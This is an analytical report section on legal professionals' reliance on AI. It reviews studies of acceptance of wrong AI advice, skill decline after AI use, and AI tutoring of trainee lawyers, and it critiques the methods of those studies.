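Both results could be accurate. If 13% of Legora's interviewees could not have done their jobs without its software, that would be four people, and the other 22 could still have expected disruption. A larger survey suggests that deep dependence is uncommon among whole departments. Frickland (2026), in *How the Top Seven Percent of Legal Teams Prove AI ROI*, reports that only 7% of 528 in-house leaders in six countries had scaled AI across their legal organisation. His employer, Axiom, sells services to legal departments that want to improve, so it has an interest in a low figure.

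### How readily people accept wrong AI advice

Concern about becoming too reliant on AI has barely changed since September 2024. In August 2025, 47% of all respondents were concerned, including 48% of public sector lawyers but only 27% of barristers. Few barristers used AI heavily, which may explain their lower concern, but public sector lawyers used it even less heavily and worried more.

"Too reliant" could mean trusting wrong answers or losing the ability to work without AI. Experiments have tested both, though few have involved lawyers.

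The closest is a randomised trial by Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, with about 100 second- and third-year law students at the University of Minnesota. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the four tasks:

1. Students had up to 75 minutes to write a memo setting out a legal rule from five sources. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI.
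2. Both groups answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Both groups had up to an hour to apply the rule to a client's problem. They could consult their first memo but not AI.
4. Both groups spent 20 minutes revising the second memo with Gemini.

In the revision task, students with weak memos improved them, while those with strong memos tended to make them worse. The researchers warned that AI could replace careful thinking when people use it to polish good work. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, had found a similar pattern with GPT-4 in law school exams, where it helped students at the bottom of the class and lowered the results of those at the top.

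Part of the decline in the Minnesota trial may be a statistical effect. Grading is never perfectly consistent, so some of the memos with the highest marks got them partly by luck. Those memos would tend to get lower marks if they were graded again, even without changes. A group that revised without AI would have shown how much of the decline was due to this effect, but every student revised with AI.

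Studies of other professions test the effect of wrong advice more directly. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When an AI label was wrong, tutors gave a wrong answer 66% of the time, even though they were working in their own field, and members of the public did so 76% of the time. Both groups did worse than people who saw no AI suggestion.

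Experience also helped in a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine (Sánchez, 2026). When the AI suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers classified about 20% of the images correctly and the most experienced about 46%. When the suggestion was right, both groups were right about 80% of the time. The review also describes a trial in which wrong advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy, so training alone may not solve the problem for law firms either.

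*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulation with 223 health professionals, correct AI advice made them ten times as likely to reach the right decision, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were alone. The tenfold increase must refer to odds, unless they were right less than 10% of the time without help. If they were right 60% of the time, multiplying the odds by ten would raise that to 94%.

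Whether advice that is sometimes wrong helps overall depends on how often it is right:

accuracy with AI = q × R + (1 − q) × W

where q is the share of AI answers that are right, R is the person's accuracy when the AI is right and W is their accuracy when it is wrong. Suppose a lawyer answers 70% of questions correctly without AI, 90% when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong. If the AI is right nine times out of ten, her accuracy rises to 85%. She would do better without it only if it were right less than 60% of the time. She over-relies on AI, because its mistakes lead her into errors that she would otherwise have avoided, but her work is more accurate on average. That won't help her if one of those errors is an invented case in a court document.

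People can also rely on AI too little. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Many of the doctors with access must have ignored advice that would have improved their answers, or failed to get it.

These results apply only partly to law. A radiologist judges an image in minutes, while a lawyer can usually open the case that an AI tool cites, so lawyers who check should accept fewer wrong answers than the radiologists did. But the review of the health professionals' study also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. If lawyers do the same, they will catch most fabricated citations but miss more unsupported propositions.

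### How well people work after using AI

The Minnesota trial found no sign that AI had weakened students' reasoning. Students who used Gemini for the first memo finished sooner and wrote better memos, by 50% to 70% according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Neither group then had AI for the closed-book questions or the second memo, and the students who had used Gemini did no worse on the questions and better on the memo. The researchers had predicted that early use of AI would reduce understanding.

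One of them, Daniel Schwarcz, told Law360 that the improvement came from a stronger grasp of the legal framework (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*). A simpler explanation is that students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so those who had used AI were working from better notes. A student who understood little but had an excellent AI-written summary could still have done well.

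The closed-book questions are the cleaner test, because students had no notes. But six questions are too few to detect a small loss in understanding. If students got about 70% right and there were about 50 in each group, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of at least seven percentage points.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found harm after much shorter use. It reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available, then lost access without warning and faced three more. They solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, while people who worked without AI throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

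That experiment was flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment excluded people who couldn't do fractions by testing them beforehand, and the gap shrank to six points, 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment used reading passages from the SAT, an American university admissions test, which is closer to legal work. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* reports that, again, people who had used AI got fewer questions right and skipped more after losing it.

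How people used AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, participants who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems without help, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated, although they had done about as well as the others on the earlier test.

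Ten minutes with a chatbot is too short for anyone to lose the ability to add fractions. The participants more likely missed some practice, or lost patience when the chatbot was taken away, and they had little reason to persist because their pay did not depend on their answers. A solicitor with a client and a deadline has much more reason to persist. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people learn less from a task when they let AI do it, but weak evidence that experienced lawyers lose skills they already have.

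Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, according to Engineer's Codex's *The truth about AI and skill retention*. They took a median of about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 without AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. Similarly, a trainee solicitor who uses AI to get through her first commercial lease may learn less about leases than if she had struggled through it herself.

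Using AI may cause a lasting decline in performance. As evidence, Liu, Christian and colleagues cite *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, which describes a randomised trial that tested students 45 days after they had studied a subject with ChatGPT or by traditional methods.

The main evidence that experienced professionals lose skills after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Sánchez reports that in examinations without AI, doctors found such growths 28.4% of the time before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% of the time afterwards, a fall of about a fifth. The study compared two periods and did not randomise anyone, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also very different from legal research. Lawyers might keep their skills for longer because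 they still read and argue about cases, or lose them faster because they do a particular kind of research less often than these doctors examine patients.

### Whether AI can teach junior lawyers

Gerrit Beckhaus of Freshfields told LexisNexis that AI can act as an on-demand tutor. It can explain why a clause exists, what each party wants from it and how it interacts with the rest of a contract. A trainee can ask a chatbot questions she might be embarrassed to ask a partner, and ask again if she doesn't understand the answer.

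Beckhaus also said that AI could reduce "the repetition needed to recognise patterns". This part of his case is more doubtful, because repetition may be how juniors learn to recognise patterns. In the fraction experiments, people who asked for hints did about as well afterwards as people who had worked alone. That suggests AI tutoring can be harmless, but not that it speeds up learning.

The Minnesota trial is the best support for Beckhaus's view, since students who started with AI later wrote better work. Schwarcz went further, telling Law360 that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer". But the trial lasted a few hours, and the researchers warned that skills might still decline with long-term use, particularly among new lawyers who never learn to "sit with a hard question".

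Some evidence from medicine suggests that training with AI can have longer-term benefits. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies on their own than conventionally trained colleagues. But the study used past records of only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the result.

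Law schools have started to act before the evidence is settled. The University of Texas changed its AI policy to prevent a loss of skills, according to Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026). In the same article, Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School called the evidence "complicated" because randomised trials had produced conflicting results.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the Minnesota students used AI to organise material that they then had to apply themselves, while many people in the fraction experiments used it to skip the work. A supervisor could follow the Minnesota example by letting a trainee use AI to get an overview of an unfamiliar area, then asking her to advise on the client's facts without AI. The common alternative is for the trainee to write the advice and then ask AI to improve it, but the strongest students'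 work tended to get worse at that step.
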